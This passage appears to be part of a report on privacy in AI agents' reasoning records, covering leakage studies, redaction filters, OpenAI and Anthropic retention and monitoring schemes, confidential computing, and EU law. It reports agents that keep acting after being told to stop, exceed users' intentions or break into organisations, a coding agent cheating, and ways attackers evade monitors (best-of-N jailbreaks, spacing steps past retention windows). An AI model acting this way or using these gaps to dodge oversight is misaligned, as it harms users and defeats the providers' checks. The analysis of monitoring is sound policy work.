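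Reasoning can also lead an agent to share more in its ordinary messages. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) set up conversations between pairs of agents, each with the invented memories of a different person. In one, an agent asking for a loan to cover adoption expenses mentioned the applicant's sobriety, which the lender did not need to know about. They scored only the messages between the agents, not their private reasoning. The leak rate is the share of details that an agent should have withheld but disclosed.

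Over six turns, the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B leaked 2.2% of such details and the non-reasoning version leaked 1.8%. The reasoning version also shared more of the information the task required, 33.0% against 27.8%. Both rates were roughly a fifth higher for the reasoning version, so its extra leakage may come from sharing more information overall as much as from poor judgement about privacy.

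Sharma and colleagues claim that reasoning models consistently leak more, but they also cite the smaller Qwen3 4B pair as a sign that reasoning alone doesn't determine leakage. Their figures for that pair conflict. They report a leak rate of 4.0% for the reasoning version, but give the non-reasoning version's rate as 4.7% in one passage and 3.6% in another, so it is unclear which version leaks more. Either way, the gap is less than one percentage point, which is too small to support a strong conclusion.

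Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, which compared ordinary models with versions that developers had retrained to reason. They gave each model emails containing five people's personal data, then asked for that data. Even after seeing examples of polite refusals, models retrained on written reasoning disclosed it in more than 80% of cases, and the privacy score fell from 77.6% to 17.3%. When the examples encouraged disclosure, the retrained models leaked slightly less than the originals, though both did badly.

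These findings don't necessarily contradict the more careful answers in the earlier experiments, because the studies changed different things. Green's test of reasoning length and Qiao's comparison changed how much a given model reasoned. Kini and colleagues compared models before and after retraining, which can make a model worse at withholding private information in ways that more reasoning may not fix. For a company choosing an office agent, the safe assumption is that a reasoning mode doesn't protect privacy in answers unless tests of that particular model show that it does.

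An attacker who can insert text into a model's input may be able to get it to repeat its reasoning. Green and colleagues tried this and compared it with an attack targeting the model's instructions, which contained the user's profile. In 24.7% of cases on average, the extracted reasoning included at least one private detail that the other attack had missed. Providers can make such attacks harder by showing callers only a summary of the reasoning, but their own monitors can still read the full text.

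Reviewers who are allowed to read the reasoning can see private information without any mistake or attack, and these studies measure this kind of exposure least directly. They count how often private details appear in the reasoning, which gives some idea of what a reviewer would find in a record. They don't show how many records people open, what those people do with the contents, or whether the users would have objected. Encryption and short storage periods reduce the number of people who can access the text, and data-protection law limits what they may do with it, but authorized reviewers still have to read some of it.

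### Removing private details before review

The obvious remedy is to redact the private parts, either while the agent is still working or afterwards in the stored copy.

Green and colleagues tried the first approach. They let a model finish its reasoning, replaced every personal detail with a placeholder, and then had the model answer from the edited text. On average, the privacy of the answers rose by 3.13 percentage points and their usefulness fell by 8.13. Privacy didn't improve at all for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, apparently because those models ignored the placeholders and took the details from the original profile. The method involves no training, so it avoids the pressure on the chain of thought that OpenAI's coding experiment showed to be risky. But the loss of usefulness is large for such a small gain in privacy, and the agent's answer is based on an altered version of its reasoning.

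Redacting the stored copy does not affect the agent's work. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), could do this. It reads a text once and marks the parts that identify people. OpenAI suggests it for uses including logging and review pipelines, and runs a modified version in its own privacy work. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists the eight categories the filter covers: the names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and identifying dates of private people, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

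The list does not include health. If the filter followed these definitions exactly, it would remove almost nothing from the office agent's reasoning, which contains no name, number or address. It would mask the insurance number in the booking form and the worker's name wherever it appeared, but it would leave the suspected multiple sclerosis, the meeting with HR and the guess that connects them. The company could add a health category only by training the filter further, because users can't change its categories while it runs.

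Masking the worker's name wouldn't hide her identity for long either. A reader on the security team would still know that somebody at the company had a referral to a neurology clinic and a meeting on Tuesday about reduced hours, and checking HR's calendar would reveal who. Qiao and colleagues describe the same problem, in which harmless fragments add up to a sensitive conclusion, but here a reviewer combines the fragments.

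OpenAI's example of the filter's output is an email about a product launch. The filter masks the names, email address and phone number, as well as the launch date, which identifies nobody. It leaves in the fact that the company is planning a launch, which an employer may consider the most confidential information in the message.

The filter also misses personal data within the categories it covers. On a large synthetic benchmark it found 98% of the personal data, measured by tokens. On synthetic medical consultations and legal questions it found 79.5% before any further training, partly because that test uses unusual account numbers. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of software that removes names and signs of race from criminal case files, reports that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the cases it sampled. The study was comparing the filter with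 its authors' own tool, but even a filter that catches 98% of names would, if its misses were independent, miss at least one name in about two thirds of files containing 54 names. The same can happen with agents' records, which can also be very long.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards masking sensitive details and penalises masking harmless text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and frontier models with tools reached 0.71. The 85 people who tried the task matched the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the details that always need masking, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. This gap is what contextual integrity would predict, and it means that better software alone can't settle what to redact.

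How much evidence a monitor loses depends on the violation. In the office case it would lose little, since the agent's admission that the worker hadn't asked it to open the folder contains no identifier. Other violations are visible only in the details that a filter removes. If an agent sent a contract to the wrong customer, a monitor could catch this by comparing the address in the request with the address on the message, but redaction would replace both with the same placeholder. An agent that used somebody else's password would look like one that used its own. If the company added a health category, a monitor might no longer see that an agent had told a manager about a diagnosis.

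If each address had its own numbered placeholder throughout the record, a monitor could tell that two addresses differed without seeing either. But the placeholders would also let a reader follow one person through the record, making that person easier to identify.

A company could also let the automated monitor read the full text and redact only what it passes to people, while allowing a reviewer to uncover a detail when the case depends on it. This seems better because it keeps the monitor's evidence intact and limits what the worker's employer sees. It would still need a filter that recognises a diagnosis. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that excessive redaction can remove context that reviewers and auditors need, but their tests measure how well the filter finds personal data, not whether a monitor or reviewer can still find violations in the redacted text.

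## How long records are kept, and who holds them

Redaction limits what a reviewer finds in a record. Under zero data retention, the provider promises to keep no record. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that checking one request at a time was no longer enough for their most capable models. They disagreed, at least at first, about whether this required providers to store customers' text.

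### Misuse that shows only across requests

Under zero data retention, automated systems still check each request as it arrives, and the provider then discards the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example of what this can miss, given by Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in. The provider has already discarded the first conversation when the later one starts.

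Keeping only the verdicts wouldn't help much here, because both conversations would have been judged harmless, and two harmless verdicts give no reason for suspicion. The system has to keep the text, or at least a fairly detailed description of it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that checks each attempt separately may block nearly all of them and still let one through. The attack is easier to detect when the filter has access to earlier attempts, because 300 versions of the same forbidden request are unlikely to have another explanation.

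Agents can also go wrong over a long task without any attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a system that continues to act after being told to stop. To detect this, a monitor needs a record of both the instruction and the agent's later actions. The office agent that opened the benefits spreadsheet is a smaller example. Opening it once might be a careless shortcut, but the employer would want to know if the agent opened it again on each of its next 20 tasks.

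All this is a good case for keeping records for a while, but it doesn't settle how long or who should hold them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" without showing that the 30 days it chose are necessary. An attacker who knows the limit can wait more than 30 days between steps. Thirty days can also be too short for an investigation. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip in Philadelphia, and under a 30-day limit the record would have been deleted six weeks earlier.

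### What zero data retention leaves behind

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs cover all use of its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, and they may contain prompts and responses. Businesses can apply for zero data retention, and if OpenAI approves, it leaves their content out of the logs.

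An agent's work can also leave text in other places, and whether that text qualifies for zero data retention depends on which part of OpenAI's service the customer's software uses. Ordinary requests for a response qualify, but stored conversations, uploaded files and OpenAI's dedicated service for agents do not. The agent service stores what an agent needs to continue a task until the customer deletes it.

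OpenAI may briefly keep some data even from a request that qualifies. If the model works in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes so the customer's software can collect it. It may also cache encrypted numbers that the model computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating the computation. These rules do not apply to images that may show child sexual abuse, because OpenAI has a legal duty to report them.

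Anything the agent sends to an outside service falls under that service's rules. If the office worker's employer had zero data retention, OpenAI would discard its copy of the neurology clinic's letter, but the letter would still be in her mail, the clinic would still have the booking form, and her employer might have a log of the errand.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models if it warns them in writing, and describes two arrangements that could replace it. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which is for cases where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

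### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retain prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The two are versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

This overrode existing zero data retention arrangements. Customers with these arrangements could turn on retention in a separate workspace or keep using older models under the old terms. On Amazon's and Google's own AI platforms, the retained data stayed with the cloud provider. Nothing changed for consumers, since Anthropic already retained their conversations.

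Anthropic retained the text because of repeated jailbreaking attempts and larger operations, such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion. By default, no employee could read it. If an automated system flagged something, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open the text, and a log that the reviewers couldn't alter would record each access. Eligible customers could add encryption keys they managed themselves.

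Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years. When real violations are rare, most flags are false, so much of the data Anthropic keeps longest could come from customers who did nothing wrong.

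Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the same article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, decided not to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles. Help Net Security explains that regulated firms often faced contractual obstacles. To treat Anthropic as another company that stored their data, they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material.

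In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

### The two companies converge

OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to look for patterns across requests while still offering zero data retention. The text would stay on infrastructure the customer controlled, automated systems would examine it, and OpenAI's staff would learn only what kind of problem the systems had found. OpenAI said customers had asked for predictability about how it would protect their content as models became more capable.

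A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was working on something similar, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI's preview may have affected when Anthropic announced its system, but it probably had little effect on the design. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks, and Help Net Security reports that some of them spent months on it.

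Until the new system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that retention was essential. Anthropic did limit the risk. According to its *Covered Models*, the offer applies to customers' own internal business applications, real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer in response to misuse. An established bank is also less likely than an anonymous account to be planning an attack. But one of Anthropic's own arguments for retention was that attackers steal honest companies' credentials, and vetting a bank doesn't prevent that. Retention probably reduces the risk by a useful amount, and Anthropic was probably willing to give up some of that reduction for a few months to keep its customers.

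Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on 23 November, nearly 12 weeks after its announcement. Eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, while support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tested it privately, Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The 30-day rule remains and now covers six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November.

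OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed it as a form of zero data retention for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The documentation also refers customers to an appendix of the white paper that OpenAI had promised for September.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
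|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | In the customer's own cloud storage, for 30 days | In storage the customer controls; OpenAI's preview gave no period |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the text | Anthropic's monitoring software, run by the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the provider's staff receive | An alert and metadata, without prompts or responses | The category and severity of the problem |
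| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" with the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of flagged transcripts | A full alert |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer; OpenAI decides from the signal whether to take action |
| Who can appeal | Anthropic's announcement mentions no appeal | The customer, who can choose to share the text with OpenAI |

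In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer held.

How often Anthropic's system reads the stored text is not entirely clear. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company's account of "occasional 15-minute scans", but the company's September announcement described a rolling window of traffic without giving its length. Metz also reports that Anthropic expects customers to find the cost of storage "immaterial". Staffing may cost them more, since they now have to handle the queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security.

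### What changes when the customer holds the record

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the company's new system gives customers "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention. It would be more accurate to say it gives them control, because 30 days of prompts and outputs still have to be stored somewhere, and software from Anthropic searches them.

The customer is also a company, whose interests differ from those of its employees. Suppose the office agent runs on Fable 5.2 and the monitor flags the errand with the spreadsheet. Under the June rule, one of a few approved reviewers at Anthropic, a stranger to the worker, would open the transcript. Under the new system, somebody on her employer's security team would open it. The alert contains no text, but it does contain the transcript's ID, and the transcript is in the employer's storage. The design protects the employer's secrets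 from Anthropic but leaves the worker's secrets open to her employer.

Her employer may have kept such a log anyway, but under the new system it must keep one to use the most capable models without Anthropic holding the text.

There are good reasons to let customers do the reviewing. Many of Anthropic's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their staff already have the training and clearance. Those staff can also judge a flag better than an outsider. For example, an employer's security team can look up whether an agent had permission to open a benefits folder, which Anthropic's reviewer can't easily tell.

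The arrangement works less well if the customer is the one misusing the agent. A firm that deliberately uses an agent to attack a competitor would receive and review the alert about its own attack. Anthropic would also get an alert, so the firm couldn't keep the attack entirely secret, but Anthropic would have to act without seeing the evidence.

Attacks that span several customers raise a similar difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation, documented by Anthropic, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If an attacker like this worked through stolen accounts at ten firms, each firm would hold a tenth of the record, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic could notice that ten customers had received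 the same kind of alert in the same week, but only if each firm's part of the record looked suspicious enough to trigger one. When Anthropic held all the text, its software could compare the sessions directly. Anthropic promises detection across time and accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement how this would work when the accounts belong to different customers.

Separate storage also makes it harder to search old records once somebody knows what to look for. Anthropic used this kind of search to discover that its models had broken into three organisations. Under separate storage, the provider could send out new detection software but couldn't read the transcripts itself, and anything older than the retention period might be gone.

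### Software that reads what staff cannot

Both companies stress that their employees can't read the stored text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that this doesn't mean their systems can't. Monitoring software has to decrypt and read a transcript to search it for signs of an attack, wherever the transcript is stored.

A customer still benefits somewhat from holding the encryption keys. A thief who copies the stored files gets only encrypted text. The customer can check its audit log to see when the software used a key, and it can revoke the key, although it would then presumably lose access to the model. But while the software is running, the text is readable in some computer's memory. The customer then depends on the software doing what the provider says, and on nobody who controls the machine looking into its memory. The same is true whenever the model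 processes a prompt, because the model also needs readable text.

Confidential computing can reduce this dependence. It runs a program in a part of a computer's memory that the processor isolates and encrypts, so the people who operate the machine can't see inside. It could be applied to monitoring as follows.

1. The monitoring program starts in the protected memory.
2. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip. This step is known as remote attestation.
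3. The customer's key service compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved. If they match, it releases the decryption key to the program.
4. The program decrypts the text, searches it, and sends out only an alert.

If the provider changed even one line of the program, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the customer's service would withhold the key. The customer could therefore verify which program had read its text, and that the machine's operator had not read it, instead of relying on a contract.

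A matching fingerprint proves that the program is the approved version, but somebody still has to inspect that version to confirm that it sends out nothing except the alert. A narrow alert makes the inspection easier. If the program can choose among, say, 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, each alert can take one of only 100 values, which is less than 7 bits of information. That is too little to carry a sentence about multiple sclerosis, which a free-text explanation could include.

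Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on this kind of infrastructure. In his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, he argues that such techniques can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit these guarantees. He also lists difficulties, which include appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because every new version has a new fingerprint. Having each customer approve each version would slow down the response to a new kind of attack, but letting the provider approve its own updates brings back much of the trust that the technique was meant to replace.

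Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on confidential computing, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay warns that this protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the systems that monitor for abuse and the makers of the hardware, among others.

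OpenAI has begun to use confidential computing, though not necessarily for monitoring. On 25 November Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced a closed test of Private Inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its model is processing them. iXBT reports that it relies on confidential computing. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical details, the customers taking part, the price or a launch date. Neither OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions confidential computing.

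If Private Inference works as OpenAI intends, the monitor will also have to run inside the protected memory, because the text won't be readable anywhere else. Of these designs, this one would protect privacy the most, but it would also leave OpenAI least able to act on its own after an incident.

### Whether the raw reasoning is kept

The two companies describe the data they do or don't retain as "prompts and model completions", "inputs and outputs" or "prompts and responses". It is unclear from these phrases whether the data includes the chain of thought.

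Anthropic's rule covers outputs that the model generates, which most naturally includes its reasoning, since the model generates that in the same way as its answer. OpenAI's promise not to retain prompts or model responses is harder to interpret, because raw reasoning that the customer never receives is arguably neither. OpenAI probably doesn't mean to keep the reasoning while discarding prompts and responses, since reasoning often repeats what was in the prompt, but a hospital or a law firm would be wise to have OpenAI confirm this in writing.

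Customer-controlled storage also poses a problem for OpenAI, which gives customers a summary instead of the raw reasoning. If OpenAI stored the raw reasoning under keys the customer held, the customer could read it. If OpenAI left it out, only checks that run while the model is working could use the reasoning, and software that searches the stored record could not. OpenAI could encrypt the reasoning with its own key before storing it, but then the customer would be keeping a record about its own staff that it couldn't read. Anthropic has less of a problem because it offers a mode that returns the raw reasoning.

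Leaving the reasoning out of the record would give the office worker only limited protection. When an agent uses a tool, the result goes back to the model as part of the next prompt. A record of prompts would therefore include the clinic's letter, her calendar and whatever the agent read in the spreadsheet, possibly including her colleagues' insurance numbers. It would omit only the agent's guess about the meeting with HR and its remark that she hadn't asked it to open the folder. The employer's security team would still hold most of the private material but would have weaker evidence about the agent's behavior.

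### Flags, appeals and people outside the schemes

Neither company had published its exact criteria for a flag when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared. The examples Anthropic gives are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Its system can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a vulnerability to enter an internal database. Judging by these examples, the office agent would probably not be flagged, because its user's access allowed it to open the file and no single errand looks like an attack.

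There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the criteria secret, since attackers could use a published list to avoid being flagged, but it doesn't apply to telling customers what happens after a flag. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. These are a particular problem for a provider that can't see the text. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and has to decide from these whether to restrict a customer's access. If its flags were as reliable as those in the invented example earlier, where one in seven was real after two stages of screening, acting on every flag would penalise six innocent customers for each guilty one. OpenAI could ask the customer first, but that would give a real attacker more time.

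An innocent customer can appeal, but the most convincing way is to show OpenAI the text, which a law firm, for example, may be forbidden to do. The customers with the strongest reasons to want this system would therefore find it hardest to clear themselves. An independent reviewer could examine the text and report only a verdict, but neither company's announcement provides for one. The employee whose session triggered the flag cannot appeal to the provider, because in both schemes the customer is her employer.

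Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when both systems were new, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI's white paper doesn't fill that gap, because it is the company's description of its own system. An outside auditor could check whether the software sends out more than it should and measure how often it raises false alarms on ordinary work. Customers have no good way to measure the false alarm rate themselves, because each sees only its own flags.

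Both schemes are for businesses. OpenAI's controls don't apply to people on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero data retention never did. Anthropic routinely retains conversations on its consumer plans. If the worker had booked her appointment from home, with an agent on her own subscription, the provider would have kept the record instead of her employer, and she couldn't have chosen to hold the keys.

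## Legal duties to log, delete and disclose

A provider can promise a customer that it will delete records after 30 days, but the law can require it to keep them longer or delete them sooner. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from some AI systems for at least six months. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars them from keeping more personal data than they need. In the United States, a court can order a company to keep conversations that its users have deleted.

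### Logs under the AI Act

The act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education and managing workers. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes, support the provider's checks after the system is on sale, and let the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor how it runs.

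Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for certain biometric systems. Companies with other systems must work out which events are relevant. An agent's tool calls almost certainly are, but it is less clear whether its raw reasoning is, since the article doesn't mention text that a model writes for itself. The office agent's opening of the benefits spreadsheet was an event, but its remark that the worker hadn't asked it to go there is closer to a comment on that event. A company could probably comply with a log that contained no reasoning.

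*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many failures to confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. Logs that captured delegation and checking would make accidents easier to investigate, but they would also record more of what employees did, such as when they stepped in and what they overlooked.

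Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control and apply unless data-protection law provides otherwise. A bank that used an agent in a high-risk system would normally have to keep its logs about six times as long as the 30 days in Anthropic's scheme. If its provider kept nothing, the duty would fall on the bank alone. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that a system often stays in use after the contract with the supplier that stores its logs has ended, so relying on the supplier is risky.

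A high-risk system also needs human oversight. Under *Article 14*, its design must let people monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too readily. Oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, but nobody has to read every record. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

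These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market when the duties start stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because providers often replace the underlying model, but the regulation does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

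### Why many agents are not high-risk

Many general office and coding agents fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, places tools that plan business trips or allocate desks outside the high-risk class. It also exempts a tool that schedules job interviews, because it performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that books a doctor's appointment is similar to these tools, and a coding agent that repairs an online shop doesn't resemble any of the listed uses.

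Marketing could make an office agent high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system presented as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Companies sell office agents as able to do almost anything, which would include screening job applicants. On a strict reading, providers would have to advertise these agents more narrowly or comply with the full rules for high-risk systems. However, the guidelines are only a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form.

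For now, companies that record their agents' activity do so mostly for their own reasons, such as safety and security. The AI Act gives them no general justification for keeping the records.

### What the GDPR restricts

The GDPR already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk, and the Omnibus leaves it almost unchanged. Its principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific purposes and not reuse it in ways that conflict with them. An employer that records agents' reasoning to catch security breaches can't later search it for signs that an employee is looking for another job. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation lets the organisation keep it in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires.

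Whether a purpose requires reading an agent's reasoning depends partly on evidence. In OpenAI's coding experiment, the monitor missed far less cheating when it could also read the reasoning, which strongly supports reading a coding agent's reasoning in training. The experiment did not cover office agents, whose records contain far more about people's health and families, so an employer would have a weaker case for reading and keeping those agents' reasoning.

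An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Monitoring the reasoning of agents used by thousands of employees would almost certainly require one. *ICO tech futures report* (2026), advice on agents from the law firm Lewis Silkin, recommends that these assessments cover agents' wider access to data and their inferences about sensitive matters such as health, religion and union membership, which the GDPR calls special categories.

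The law protects these categories more strictly. A company usually justifies security monitoring by its legitimate interests, but for health data it must also meet one of a short list of conditions, such as having explicit consent. An employer might therefore be able to justify keeping most of the office agent's record but not the suspected diagnosis.

The worker also has a right of access, so she could ask for a copy of her personal data, the reasons for holding it, the recipients and the storage period. She would learn what the agent had written about her if anyone still had the text. If the agent ran on an OpenAI model that returns only summaries, her employer might not have the raw reasoning, and OpenAI might argue that releasing it would reveal trade secrets. A company can protect trade secrets and other people's data when it answers a request, but it can't withhold everything for those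 reasons.

### Whether an agent's guess is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The definition covers opinions as well as facts, and information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The office agent's guess that an illness explained the worker's meeting with HR is an opinion about her, so it is very probably her personal data even if it is wrong.

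Not every sentence in an agent's reasoning is necessarily personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the legal analysis in a residence permit file was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about him in it were. The agent's remark that opening the spreadsheet was "the quickest way" looks more like the analysis than the facts. But if the employer used the remark to decide whether to discipline the worker, *Nowak* suggests that it would relate to her because of its effect on her.

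An agent's log may also contain wrong guesses about a worker. People can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, but the court said in *Nowak* that a candidate can't use this right to correct her exam answers afterwards, because the script accurately records what she wrote. An employer could likewise argue that a log accurately records what the agent wrote. That argument is reasonable when an investigator is studying the agent, but weak when a manager treats the guess as a fact about the worker. Attaching a correction to the log would preserve the original record for the investigator and show the manager that the guess was wrong. It would help to do this early. Turkey's data-protection authority warns that an agent may carry an early mistake into later steps, according to Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026).

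Removing names doesn't necessarily take a record outside the GDPR. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains that under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. However, a company that processes data on another organisation's instructions must treat it as personal if that organisation can identify the people in it. The worker's employer could identify her from HR's calendar, so a log without her name would remain personal data for the employer and for any contractor that searched it on the employer's behalf. *Privacy Corner* describes this as hard to follow, since an independent recipient of the same log might face no restrictions.

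The definition of personal data is also in dispute. Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the board strongly opposed a Commission proposal that it believed would significantly narrow the definition.

### What regulators have said about agents

The EU's data-protection supervisor and the national data-protection authorities of the UK, Spain and Turkey published reports or guidance on agents between November 2025 and March 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which presented its report as "early thoughts", warned that organisations might define their purposes too broadly or give agents unrestricted access to data, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). Owners of general-purpose agents are tempted to name "assistance" as the purpose, which excludes almost nothing.

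The Spanish authority's guidance deals more directly with what agents store. Badin (2026), in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, notes that the guidance distinguishes the memory an agent uses during a task from the memory it keeps for long-term learning. Both can contain personal data and need controls. An employer that deletes a log but leaves the diagnosis in the agent's long-term memory has not fully deleted the data.

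The Spanish guidance also suggests a "Rule of 2", under which a system should never combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action. The office agent combines all three, because anybody can email the worker, the agent can read her medical letters, and it submits forms without asking. A monitor that reads the record afterwards doesn't change this. Asking the worker to approve each form would remove the autonomous action but make the agent somewhat less convenient.

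Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies in Europe, and 72% of its supervisory decisions on AI involved problems with transparency. According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, some companies had deliberately withheld information, arguing that people who know about a fraud detector can evade it. The commission replied that companies must inform people before processing their data, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. A company that monitors agents could make the same argument. It can probably keep its detection rules confidential, but not the fact that it reads the agents' reasoning.

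Malcolm (2026) writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the ICO will publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. An international assembly of privacy regulators adopted a resolution on agents in November 2026.

### The New York Times order

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to find conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

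It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never had their data. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the business and university versions, were also exempt.

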